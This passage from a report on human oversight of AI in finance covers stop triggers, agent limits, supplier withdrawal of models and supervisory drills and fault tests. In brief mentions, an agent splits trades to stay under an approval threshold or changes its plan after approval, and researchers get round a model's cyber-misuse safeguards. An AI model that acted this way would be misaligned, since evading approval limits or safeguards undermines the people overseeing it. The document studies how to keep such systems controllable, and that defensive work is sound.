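| Execution: the firm's count of sales and the broker's differ by 2,000 shares for 30 seconds | Software pauses new orders at once; the trader has 60 seconds to decide before it cancels open ones | The same people | The broker's trading desk | A trader and a risk officer, once the counts agree |
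| Adviser: a portfolio exceeds the risk allowed by the client's answers | Software holds the recommendation at once; a reviewer answers within one working day | Any reviewer or compliance officer | A qualified human adviser | The reviewer releases or replaces the single recommendation |
| Adviser: reviewers find 2 unsuitable recommendations in a day | The reviewer suspends new recommendations within 15 minutes | The same people | Human advisers, with a phone line for urgent sales | Compliance and head of advice, after a check of recent clients |
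| Any system: the supplier changes or withdraws the model | Software switches to the fallback at once; the owner responds within an hour for high-tier systems and a day for others | The owner or any person listed for that system | The fallback for that system | The owner and a risk officer, after tests of the new version |

The two execution triggers overlap on purpose. A broken sales feed that doesn't change the order rate wouldn't trigger the 30-order limit, but it would still produce a difference between the counts. If both counts came from the same faulty feed, the order limit would still protect the fund, because it is based on the number of orders sent.

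The summariser has the slowest response and no automatic stop. Two errors in 20 would be consistent with a true error rate from about 1% to 32%, so the senior analyst needs to look at what went wrong. Two wrong company names might share a simple cause, while two missing profit warnings would justify suspending the system that afternoon.

### Records and review

For every stop, the firm records when the fault began, when the first alert appeared, when someone saw it, when that person decided to act, and when the system reached a safe state. It also records whether the fault was real and what the stop cost. The FSB's June draft recommended tracking when people override AI and using the patterns to improve the system and its oversight. If reviewers repeatedly correct the same kind of portfolio, the firm should probably fix the adviser, but a reviewer who makes far more corrections than colleagues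 do may have misunderstood the task.

The firm can use its records of false alarms to adjust its triggers. If differences between the sales counts cause 60 pauses a year and none reveals a fault, the broker's feed may be arriving late. The firm could wait 45 seconds instead of 30 before pausing, provided that the order limit still protects it during the extra time.

The asset manager reviews high-tier systems every quarter and the others every year. It also reviews a system after any stop, model change or new permission. Better Markets wants firms to reassess an AI system whenever it behaves outside its documented scope. This is a useful addition because a system may do so even when nobody has changed it. If the summariser starts suggesting trades without being asked, its old tier may be wrong.

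Temporary changes to limits need an expiry date. Citigroup raised one threshold during the pandemic and didn't review it for two years. If the asset manager relaxes a limit for a volatile week, its software should restore the old one the following Monday unless a risk officer renews the change.

### What a ten-person firm can leave out

AI Consortium members thought smaller firms might adopt AI faster and rely more on outside suppliers, but struggle to build governance and expertise at the same pace. A ten-person firm can't have a separate monitoring desk, but it can put its policy on one page. It could use two tiers instead of three and list only the systems, their owners, a few triggers and the phone numbers to call. One person could own several systems and keep the records. The firm could also buy its automatic limits from its broker.

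For low-risk uses, the people who use a system can test and monitor it themselves, as GFMA suggests. The firm's chatbot for drafting meeting notes needs little more than a rule against entering clients' details.

Even a small firm has to keep some parts of the policy, because it may be less able to survive a fault. A loss of €1.1 million would embarrass the €8 billion manager but could bankrupt a proprietary trader with €1 million of capital. Better Markets similarly argues that minimum oversight should depend on a system's risk, not the firm's size.

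The ten-person firm should keep:

- a list of its AI systems
- a hard limit that works outside any system that trades or moves money
- two people who can stop each high-risk system, with no duty to ask first
- a written safe state and a manual way to serve clients
- a second person's approval before a restart
- a dated record of each stop and change

If one of the two people is on holiday and the other falls ill, the firm shouldn't run the system. It may also have to run its execution system for fewer hours than a larger rival, because it can't cover the night. That is a disadvantage of being small, but leaving a high-risk system unattended would be worse. Being small also doesn't exempt the firm from legal duties such as the EU's requirement for kill functionality.

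### Extra controls for AI agents

Suppose the asset manager lets an agent rebalance portfolios but requires human approval for any trade above €50,000. The agent could still make 20 trades of €49,000 and move €980,000 without approval. This could happen even if the agent weren't trying to evade the rule, because its plan might involve many small trades. The firm therefore also needs a cumulative threshold, such as €200,000 a day, that counts trades by all the agents working on the same portfolio.

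An approval must apply to a specific action. If a person approves the sale of 2,000 shares at €20 or more, a separate program should check that the order matches the approved share, quantity and minimum price, because the agent could revise its plan between the approval and the order. The approval should expire after a few minutes, in case the market or the client's circumstances change.

The FSB's June draft recommended giving agents and any sub-agents only the access they need for their tasks. The rebalancing agent needs to read holdings and propose trades, but it doesn't need to change clients' bank details, raise its own limits or create new accounts. The draft also suggested giving each agent its own identifier and recording which tools and data it uses. If the rebalancing agent starts reading the records of clients outside its task, the firm can restrict it before it places a bad trade.

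Access should also be easy to withdraw. The firm can give the agent a credential that expires after 15 minutes and renew it only while the agent behaves normally. If an overseer tries to revoke the credential and fails, access still ends within 15 minutes. An agent limited to one trade a minute could make at most 15 more trades in that time. The overseer also has to revoke the credentials of any sub-agents, or they may continue the task.

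Revoking the agent's access doesn't cancel orders that have already reached the broker. The stop therefore has to include a gateway that blocks new instructions and a separate command that cancels open orders. Both should work regardless of what the agent does. In June, AI Consortium members discussed "execution boundaries" of this kind, which separate a language model's unpredictable reasoning from the fixed rules of the software that acts on it. They thought the techniques for building these guardrails were increasingly well established.

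### Contracts for bought-in models

A firm remains responsible for how it uses a model it has bought. The presenter of IA talks AI asked whether a firm could use contracts to share that responsibility with the developer, but Nathanail thought making this the main aim would be a mistake. The firm still chooses which data the model can access and how its output can be used.

The asset manager's contract with the supplier should give the firm the information it needs to monitor the service, the right to audit it, and help with moving to another supplier if the contract ends. It should also require notice of new versions and let the firm stay on the old one while it tests the replacement. The firm should have the right to suspend the system without the supplier's help. It also needs its own stop control for the execution system, because using a contractual right would take too long to protect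 the firm from a runaway sale.

A mid-sized firm may not get all these terms. GFMA told the FSB that financial firms may lack bargaining power with AI providers and that plans to replace a provider have limits. Major providers often have their own guardrails, logs and control interfaces, so a firm can't simply copy its controls from one to another. Participants in the Bank's roundtables also expected substitution to become harder as firms build models into agents throughout their business. AI Consortium members reported in February that suppliers often make updates at short notice.

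The FSB suggested extra testing before deployment, limiting the model to low-risk uses, or closer human oversight for cases where the asset manager can't get enough information or notice. For example, the firm might use the model for summaries but not for advice. If no such control brings the risk to an acceptable level, the firm should choose another model or do without one.

The firm compares each new version with the old one on the same set of past cases. For the adviser, these might be 200 clients for whom qualified staff have already agreed suitable portfolios. Average performance can hide a serious change, so the firm also reviews the cases where the two versions give different answers. A new version that performs better for 190 clients but recommends too many shares for the ten most cautious isn't ready.

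### When a provider withdraws a model

A model can also become unavailable without notice. The AI company Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the American government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 p.m. in Washington. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

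Willison (2026), a software developer, had been sending Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 p.m. Washington time, four hours and 38 minutes after the order. He received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model.

The order arrived on a Friday evening, when most financial markets were closed. If the cut-off had come at the same time on a Tuesday, it would have been 10:59 on Wednesday morning in Tokyo, during trading. A contract that promised 30 days' notice wouldn't have kept the model running, because Anthropic had to obey the order at once.

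Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic argued that the finding did not justify a withdrawal because less capable models could identify the same software weaknesses. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. On 30 June, Anthropic had no date for restoring it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

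Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a firm could have switched to Opus 4.8 that night. But Opus 4.8 might have interpreted clients' answers differently, so switching the asset manager's AI adviser to it would have been safe only if the firm had already tested it. A fallback from the same provider would also have been useless if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models. The asset manager therefore keeps a tested model from another provider as the fallback for its summariser, and human advisers as the fallback for its AI adviser. Its execution system doesn't depend on an outside language model.

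Fable 5 also returned with different safeguards. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests, and expected it to flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. A firm that used Fable 5 to maintain its trading software might therefore have received work from two models under the same name. It would have needed to record which model produced each piece of code, and to test the returning service as a new version before using it again.

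## How supervisors can test whether the mechanisms work

A supervisor can test a policy like the asset manager's because it names people, limits and response times. IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026), published both within a full report and as a standalone extract for use during on-site inspections, can help examiners prepare. A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026) points out that the toolkit complements national frameworks without replacing them. An examiner who wants to see a firm stop a system therefore needs the power under national law to require it.

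### The IOSCO toolkit

On *IA talks AI*, Nathanail described the toolkit's three layers. The first sets out themes for supervisors to consider, including governance, model risk, disclosure, market risk and cybersecurity. The second contains questions about outsourcing, disclosures, governance, and record keeping and reporting, for use in visits to firms and reviews of many firms at once. It also suggests sources that examiners can check to see whether a firm's answers match what is happening. The third contains indicators for tracking the use of AI across firms and sectors over time.

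In its 2021 guidance, IOSCO asked regulators to consider what information they might require from firms that use AI. The toolkit goes further by giving examiners questions to ask and ways to check the answers.

Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* explains that supervisors may consider whether a person would detect and resolve a problem before it caused harm. IOSCO warns that human overseers may be prone to automation bias and unable to oversee some processes adequately. It wants firms to consider whether overseers know the system's design and limits, and whether anyone is accountable for the oversight.

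IOSCO defines a human-on-the-loop system as one that acts unless a person disapproves. Examiners can therefore run a timed test of whether the person manages to disapprove before the action takes effect. IOSCO's human-in-control level is broader than ipushpull's account suggested, because it allows the AI to make recommendations that a person is free to ignore.

Nathanail said firms should be able to demonstrate the human involvement and means of shutdown that supervisors expect. She also expects firms to document board and senior management decisions and to monitor the model at all times. Someone should then be able to work out what happened even after the people who ran the system have left.

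Examiners can't establish how long it takes to stop an AI system just by asking questions and reading documents. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight as monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. A firm could answer every governance question well and still fail at any of the three. Examiners therefore need a series of tests, starting with simple ones that can rule out obvious failures.

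### Policies, interviews and logs

Supervisors can read the policy in an hour or two. A specific policy shows that the firm has decided who may stop each system and on what evidence, but not that anyone would follow it. The firm may have copied the text from a template, or the named deputy may have left. Comparing the names with the current staff list and the system's access rights would reveal a deputy who has left. For AI agents, examiners can ask for the risk-based approval triggers that the FSB now recommends, as CNA reported, and use each trigger as a test case.

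Interviews show whether the people named in the policy know what to do. The examiner should interview them separately and describe a fault without mentioning the policy, for example that the screen has shown no completed sales for two minutes while orders are speeding up. If a trader would call the portfolio manager before stopping the system, the trader either doesn't know about the right to stop it or doesn't trust that right. Staff can rehearse good answers, and someone who answers well may still freeze during a real failure. Asking them to open the stop screen during the interview will at least reveal expired passwords.

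Logs of past interventions show how staff behaved in real cases, when they didn't know an examiner would be interested. The examiner can reconstruct each stop from the first sign of the fault to the restart. However, a firm could leave out an embarrassing stop, and a fault that nobody noticed may not be logged at all. The examiner should therefore get the order records from the broker and search them for breaches. If the records show that the execution system exceeded 30 orders in a minute five times, but the firm logged only three stops, the firm has to explain the other two breaches.

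Unsynchronized clocks can also distort measured response times. Suppose the clock on the computer that records alerts is 20 seconds fast, while the broker's clock is right. An alert at 10:00:00 appears in the log as 10:00:20. If the broker receives the cancellation at 10:00:30, a 30-second response looks like a 10-second one.

### Drills

In an announced drill, the firm shows examiners how it stops a system at a time agreed in advance. A successful drill proves that the controls work under that day's conditions and that at least one person can use them. A failed drill is strong evidence of a problem, because the firm had every chance to prepare. Success is much weaker evidence that the firm could handle a real fault, because it can put its best trader on duty and choose a quiet hour, and everyone is expecting the fault. The drill therefore measures fairly well how long the stop takes to work,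 but shows almost nothing about how long staff take to notice a fault and decide what to do.

An unannounced drill also measures those delays. A few people, such as the head of risk and a contact at the broker, know about it, but the overseer sees what looks like a real fault. Examiners can run it when the deputy is on duty. The firm might still conceal a weakness if someone leaks the date, or if the overseer can recognise a drill because the system uses a special account. A single drill also tests only one person's response to one fault.

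Frequent drills could lead staff to assume that a real fault is another drill. The firm can reduce this danger by requiring staff to treat every fault as real until the head of risk says otherwise.

### Planting faults in a replica

A replica is a working copy of the system that can't send orders to the market or messages to clients. Examiners can freeze its data feed, give it duplicate orders or disconnect its stop control, and repeat each test hundreds of times. They can also try faults that would be too dangerous to cause in a live system. For a system that relies on human approval, they can plant unsuitable recommendations in the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Each planted recommendation needs a hidden label so that, if the reviewer approves it, software removes it before it reaches a client.

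Building a replica can take weeks, so this is usually the most expensive test. It shows how the copy responds to the planted faults, but the live system might respond differently if the firm has given the copy newer software, cleaner data or broader access. At Citigroup, for example, a replica built from the specification would have had a working check for repeated orders, which a bug had disabled in the live system. Examiners should compare the two systems' settings before the test, and should still watch a drill of the live system's stop control.

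Examiners need to run the same test repeatedly on systems built on generative AI. IOSCO warns that such systems are hard to predict and test, partly because they are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose an agent exceeds its trading authority in one run out of 20. A single run would miss the problem 95% of the time, and five runs would miss it 77% of the time. Examiners would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

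### What to measure

Suppose examiners switch off the automatic limits in a replica of the fund's execution system, so that the trader has to act, and then freeze its sales feed at 10:00:00. The system speeds up to ten orders a second, each for 500 shares. The trader acknowledges an alert at 10:00:12 and presses the stop button at 10:00:40. The system sends its last new order at 10:00:42, and by 10:00:50 the simulated broker has confirmed that no orders remain open.

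| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the start of the fault until a person notices it | 12 seconds |
| Time to decide | From noticing the fault until giving the stop command | 28 seconds |
| Time to take effect | From the stop command until no order can trade | 10 seconds |
| Escaped actions | Orders sent or completed after the stop command | 20 new orders, for 10,000 shares, plus any older orders that traded |
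| State of orders and positions | Open orders, and any difference between the firm's records and the broker's | No open orders; the two counts of shares sold still differ |
| Safe restart | Whether the system stays off until the firm has met its conditions for restarting | Staff refuse to restart while the counts differ |

The log records when the trader presses the button, so the measured decision time includes the time spent finding the button. Firms should report their slowest times as well as the average. For example, nine stops of 20 seconds and one of five minutes average 48 seconds, so the average alone would not show the five-minute stop, which is the only dangerous one.

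Three other measures need many cases. The first is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Examiners should also report how many good outputs the reviewers reject, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. Counting every error equally can also mislead. Suppose 40 planted errors would each cost €1,000 and ten would each cost €50,000. A reviewer who catches 35 of the small ones and none of the large ones has caught 70% of the errors, but these account for only about 6% of the potential loss.

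The needless-stop rate is the share of stops for which the firm later finds no fault. A high rate may be acceptable if each stop costs the firm little. Examiners should consider the rate alongside the total cost of those stops, and ask whether managers have criticised anyone for making one. A firm that has never had a needless stop may have staff who wait too long to intervene.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

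The override rate is the share of the AI's outputs that a reviewer rejects or changes. If it is very low, the system may be good, or the reviewer may be approving everything out of habit.

Suppose two firms each have an AI adviser that makes 1,000 recommendations, and reviewers at each firm change five unsuitable ones. Both firms report an override rate of 0.5%. At the first firm, six recommendations were unsuitable, so the reviewers caught 83% of them and one client received bad advice. At the second, 50 were unsuitable, so the reviewers caught 10% and 45 clients received bad advice. If examiners planted 20 similar errors at each firm, they would expect the reviewers to catch about 17 at the first and two at the second.

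Before they plant any test cases, examiners can check existing records for signs of inattentive review. For example, the log might show that someone approved 30 recommendations in 20 minutes, an average of 40 seconds each, when a single review should take ten minutes. Examiners can also check whether reviewers overrode the system more often after a new version started making more mistakes, as attentive reviewers should.

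A high override rate is ambiguous too, since reviewers may be correcting a poor system or rejecting good advice that they distrust. To interpret the rate, examiners need a sample of cases in which they know the right answer.

### How many tests are enough

After 20 successful drills in a row, the true failure rate of a stop could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If a stop fails with probability p each time, the probability of 20 successes is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 13.9%. After n successes in a row, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

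| Successes in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5 months |
| 20 | 14% | 1 year and 8 months |
| 59 | Just under 5% | Nearly 5 years |
| 299 | Just under 1% | Nearly 25 years |

A single failure makes a large difference. If one of 20 drills fails, the upper limit rises to about 22%.

No firm can run 299 realistic drills with its traders before its staff and systems change. It could run 299 automated tests of its order limits in a replica in about 25 hours, at five minutes each, but those tests would not show how traders behave. The tests also have to be independent, because a firm that runs the same test 299 times with the same settings learns mostly about one situation.

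A few drills can still expose a very unreliable control. If a stop fails half the time, there is an 88% chance that it will fail at least once in three drills. A supervisor can also learn about a whole sector by testing many firms once each. If six out of 60 randomly chosen firms fail, the best estimate is that 10% of firms in the sector would fail the drill, with a plausible range of about 5% to 20%.

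If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81% (using Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). If the firm has promised to catch 80%, this result is worrying, but the firm could still be keeping its promise because 80% is just inside the interval. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take roughly 320 planted errors.

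The interval also assumes that each error is a separate test and that reviewers are similarly good at catching errors. If five people each check ten errors, one might catch all ten while another catches three. Ten cases are too few to judge an individual closely, because someone who catches seven could have a true catch rate from 40% to 89%.

The frequency of planted errors also matters, because reviewers who meet 50 in one afternoon will soon start looking for them. At the asset manager, the adviser makes 30 recommendations a day, so planting one error a week would put an error in roughly one of every 150 recommendations. That is closer to ordinary work, but the firm would need about a year to collect 50 results and may have changed the model in the meantime.

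### A one-day examination of the execution system

Two examiners could test the asset manager's execution system in a day, provided the firm already has a replica. They tell the firm the date but not what the fault will be. The head of risk and the broker know there will be a drill, but the traders don't. The drill should take place before the staff watch the examiners test the replica.

| Time | What the examiners do | What would concern them |
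|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Compare the policy with the staff list and access rights | A person on the list has left or can't log in |
| 9:45 | Interview a trader and a risk officer separately, each at the stop screen | Either would ask for permission before stopping |
| 10:45 | Reconstruct the last three stops and search the broker's records for other breaches | The firm's log leaves out a breach |
| 12:15 | Run an unannounced drill while the deputy is on duty | The deputy doesn't respond within the 60 seconds that the policy allows |
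| 13:00 | Compare orders and positions with the replica's simulated broker | An order is still open, or nobody can explain a difference |
| 13:30 | Ask staff to restart with the fault still present | They agree, or the software lets one person restart it |
| 14:15 | Run 20 planted faults in the replica, some with missing prices or twice the usual peak of orders | Any limit or cancellation fails |
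| 16:00 | Agree the facts with the responsible senior manager and set a date for repairs and a retest | The manager can't say who will do the repairs |

For the drill, the head of risk waits until the morning's real sale has finished, then connects the deputy's usual screens to the replica. The examiners freeze the sales feed and make the system send 20 orders a minute. They keep the rate below the automatic limit of 30 because software would otherwise stop the system before the deputy needed to act.

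If every order is filled immediately, the firm's and the broker's share counts differ by 2,000 after 12 seconds. Under the policy, software should pause new orders 30 seconds later, by which time the system has sent 14 orders totaling 7,000 shares. If the deputy doesn't answer within the 60 seconds allowed, the software cancels any open orders. This keeps the fund safe, but the examiners learn that nobody was monitoring the system.

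If the replica tests and the drill went well, the examiners would have good evidence about the most basic failures, and the measured times would give them a baseline for the next visit. The results wouldn't certify the system, because a failure rate of 14% would still be possible after 20 successful replica tests, and one drill can't show how every trader would behave.

### A lighter examination for a small firm

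For a ten-person firm, one examiner could do most of the work by video in about three hours. The examiner checks the list of AI systems and the phone numbers, then asks the person who doesn't normally run the execution system to show how to stop it. That person also enters an order just above the hard limit in the broker's test environment, and the broker sends the examiner its record of the rejection.

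The examiner can also check the broker's order records against the holiday dates of the two people who can stop the system. If the system traded on a day when both were absent, the firm left it unattended, regardless of its policy.

Within the next month, the examiner phones one of the two people without warning during trading hours. That person has five minutes to stop the system in the test environment, and then must get the other's approval to restart it. This test doesn't show whether either person would notice a real fault, so the examiner should add an unannounced drill with a planted fault if the firm trades quickly or with a lot of borrowed money.

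### The precedent in DORA

The EU already requires some financial firms to test their staff without warning. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for how financial firms manage technology risks. Under Article 26, firms that their authorities select must carry out threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers use intelligence about real criminals and hostile states to plan a realistic attack, then try to break into the live systems behind the firm's critical or important functions. The article exempts the smallest firms, including small investment firms with few connections to others.

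The staff who defend the systems don't know about the attack, but a small control team inside the firm does and can suspend it if it becomes dangerous. Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 requires the active attack to last at least 12 weeks. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review it together to see what the defenders missed. The firm gives its authority a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs, and the authority attests that the firm carried out the test properly.

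Much of this would work for AI oversight, especially the secrecy, the control team and the joint review. The regulation also shows that legislators will accept some risk to live systems in return for realistic evidence. A supervisor could combine the two tests, for example by having the attackers corrupt the data that an AI agent reads while the examiners measure how long overseers take to notice the problem and stop the agent.

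Stopping a live AI adviser, however, interrupts its service to clients, whereas penetration testers can usually show that they can reach a system without damaging it. Three years is also too long between tests of a model that changes every few months. For most systems, a better guide is Article 24 of DORA, which requires all but the very smallest firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Those tests could include the stop control.

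### Objections to testing

Trading firms may object that live tests can disrupt markets, and a drill that leaves a position unhedged could cause the kind of loss it is meant to prevent. Examiners can avoid most of this danger by introducing faults only in a replica of the system and keeping live tests small. A live test might stop one strategy during a quiet hour, with its positions fully hedged and the broker on the phone.

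Suppose monthly live stops cost the asset manager €2,000 each in delayed trades, or €24,000 a year, and a failed stop could lead to the €1.1 million loss estimated for the fund. The drills then pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly probability of that loss by more than about 2.2 percentage points. A firm whose live stops cost ten times as much would have a stronger case for testing mostly in a replica.

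Live tests at several firms at once would be harder to justify. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) thinks simultaneous responses by many AI systems to the same news may become a bigger cause of flash crashes than programming mistakes, according to Business Standard's *IMF urges stronger AI safeguards as India deepens financial sector adoption*. A supervisor that made ten trading firms stop together could remove buyers from the market, much as the pauses of 2010 did, so it should test that situation in a simulation.

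Another objection is that firms will rehearse for the test. Some rehearsal is welcome, since a trader who has practised cancelling orders will probably do it faster in a real failure. Rehearsal becomes a problem when a firm prepares only for the test, as Volkswagen did with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced its diesel cars' pollution only during them. A firm could similarly give its replica stricter limits than its live system.

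Examiners can make tests harder to game by choosing the fault, the hour and the overseer at random, and by comparing the replica's settings with the live ones. They should also keep some faults out of any published guidance. Because the standalone toolkit is public, firms can prepare answers to its questions more easily than they can prepare a month of the broker's order records.

The objection that supervisors lack the skills is harder to answer. According to Business Standard, the IMF thinks supervisors will need stronger technical skills and may have to draw on specialised outside institutions. The expertise is especially scarce in emerging markets. Most authorities that answered IOSCO's survey weren't using AI in their own monitoring, and only a few had real-time monitoring tools.

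Examiners need little knowledge of AI for many of the tests, such as timing how long a stop takes, comparing two sets of order records or phoning a deputy. But planting realistic faults in an AI agent requires specialists, whom a supervisor could hire or share with other authorities. The supervisor could also let the firm's engineers build the fault, as long as the examiner chooses it and checks that it works. An examiner who can't judge whether a planted fault is realistic might pass a firm that has caught only easy ones.

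Disruption Banking's *IOSCO publishes Report on Supervisory Technology (SupTech)* (2026) describes a survey of 49 jurisdictions in which authorities were increasingly trying to build supervisory technology into their core work. Software that searches brokers' records for breaches that have no matching stop would be a useful early project, because it would let a small team check many firms before deciding which to visit.
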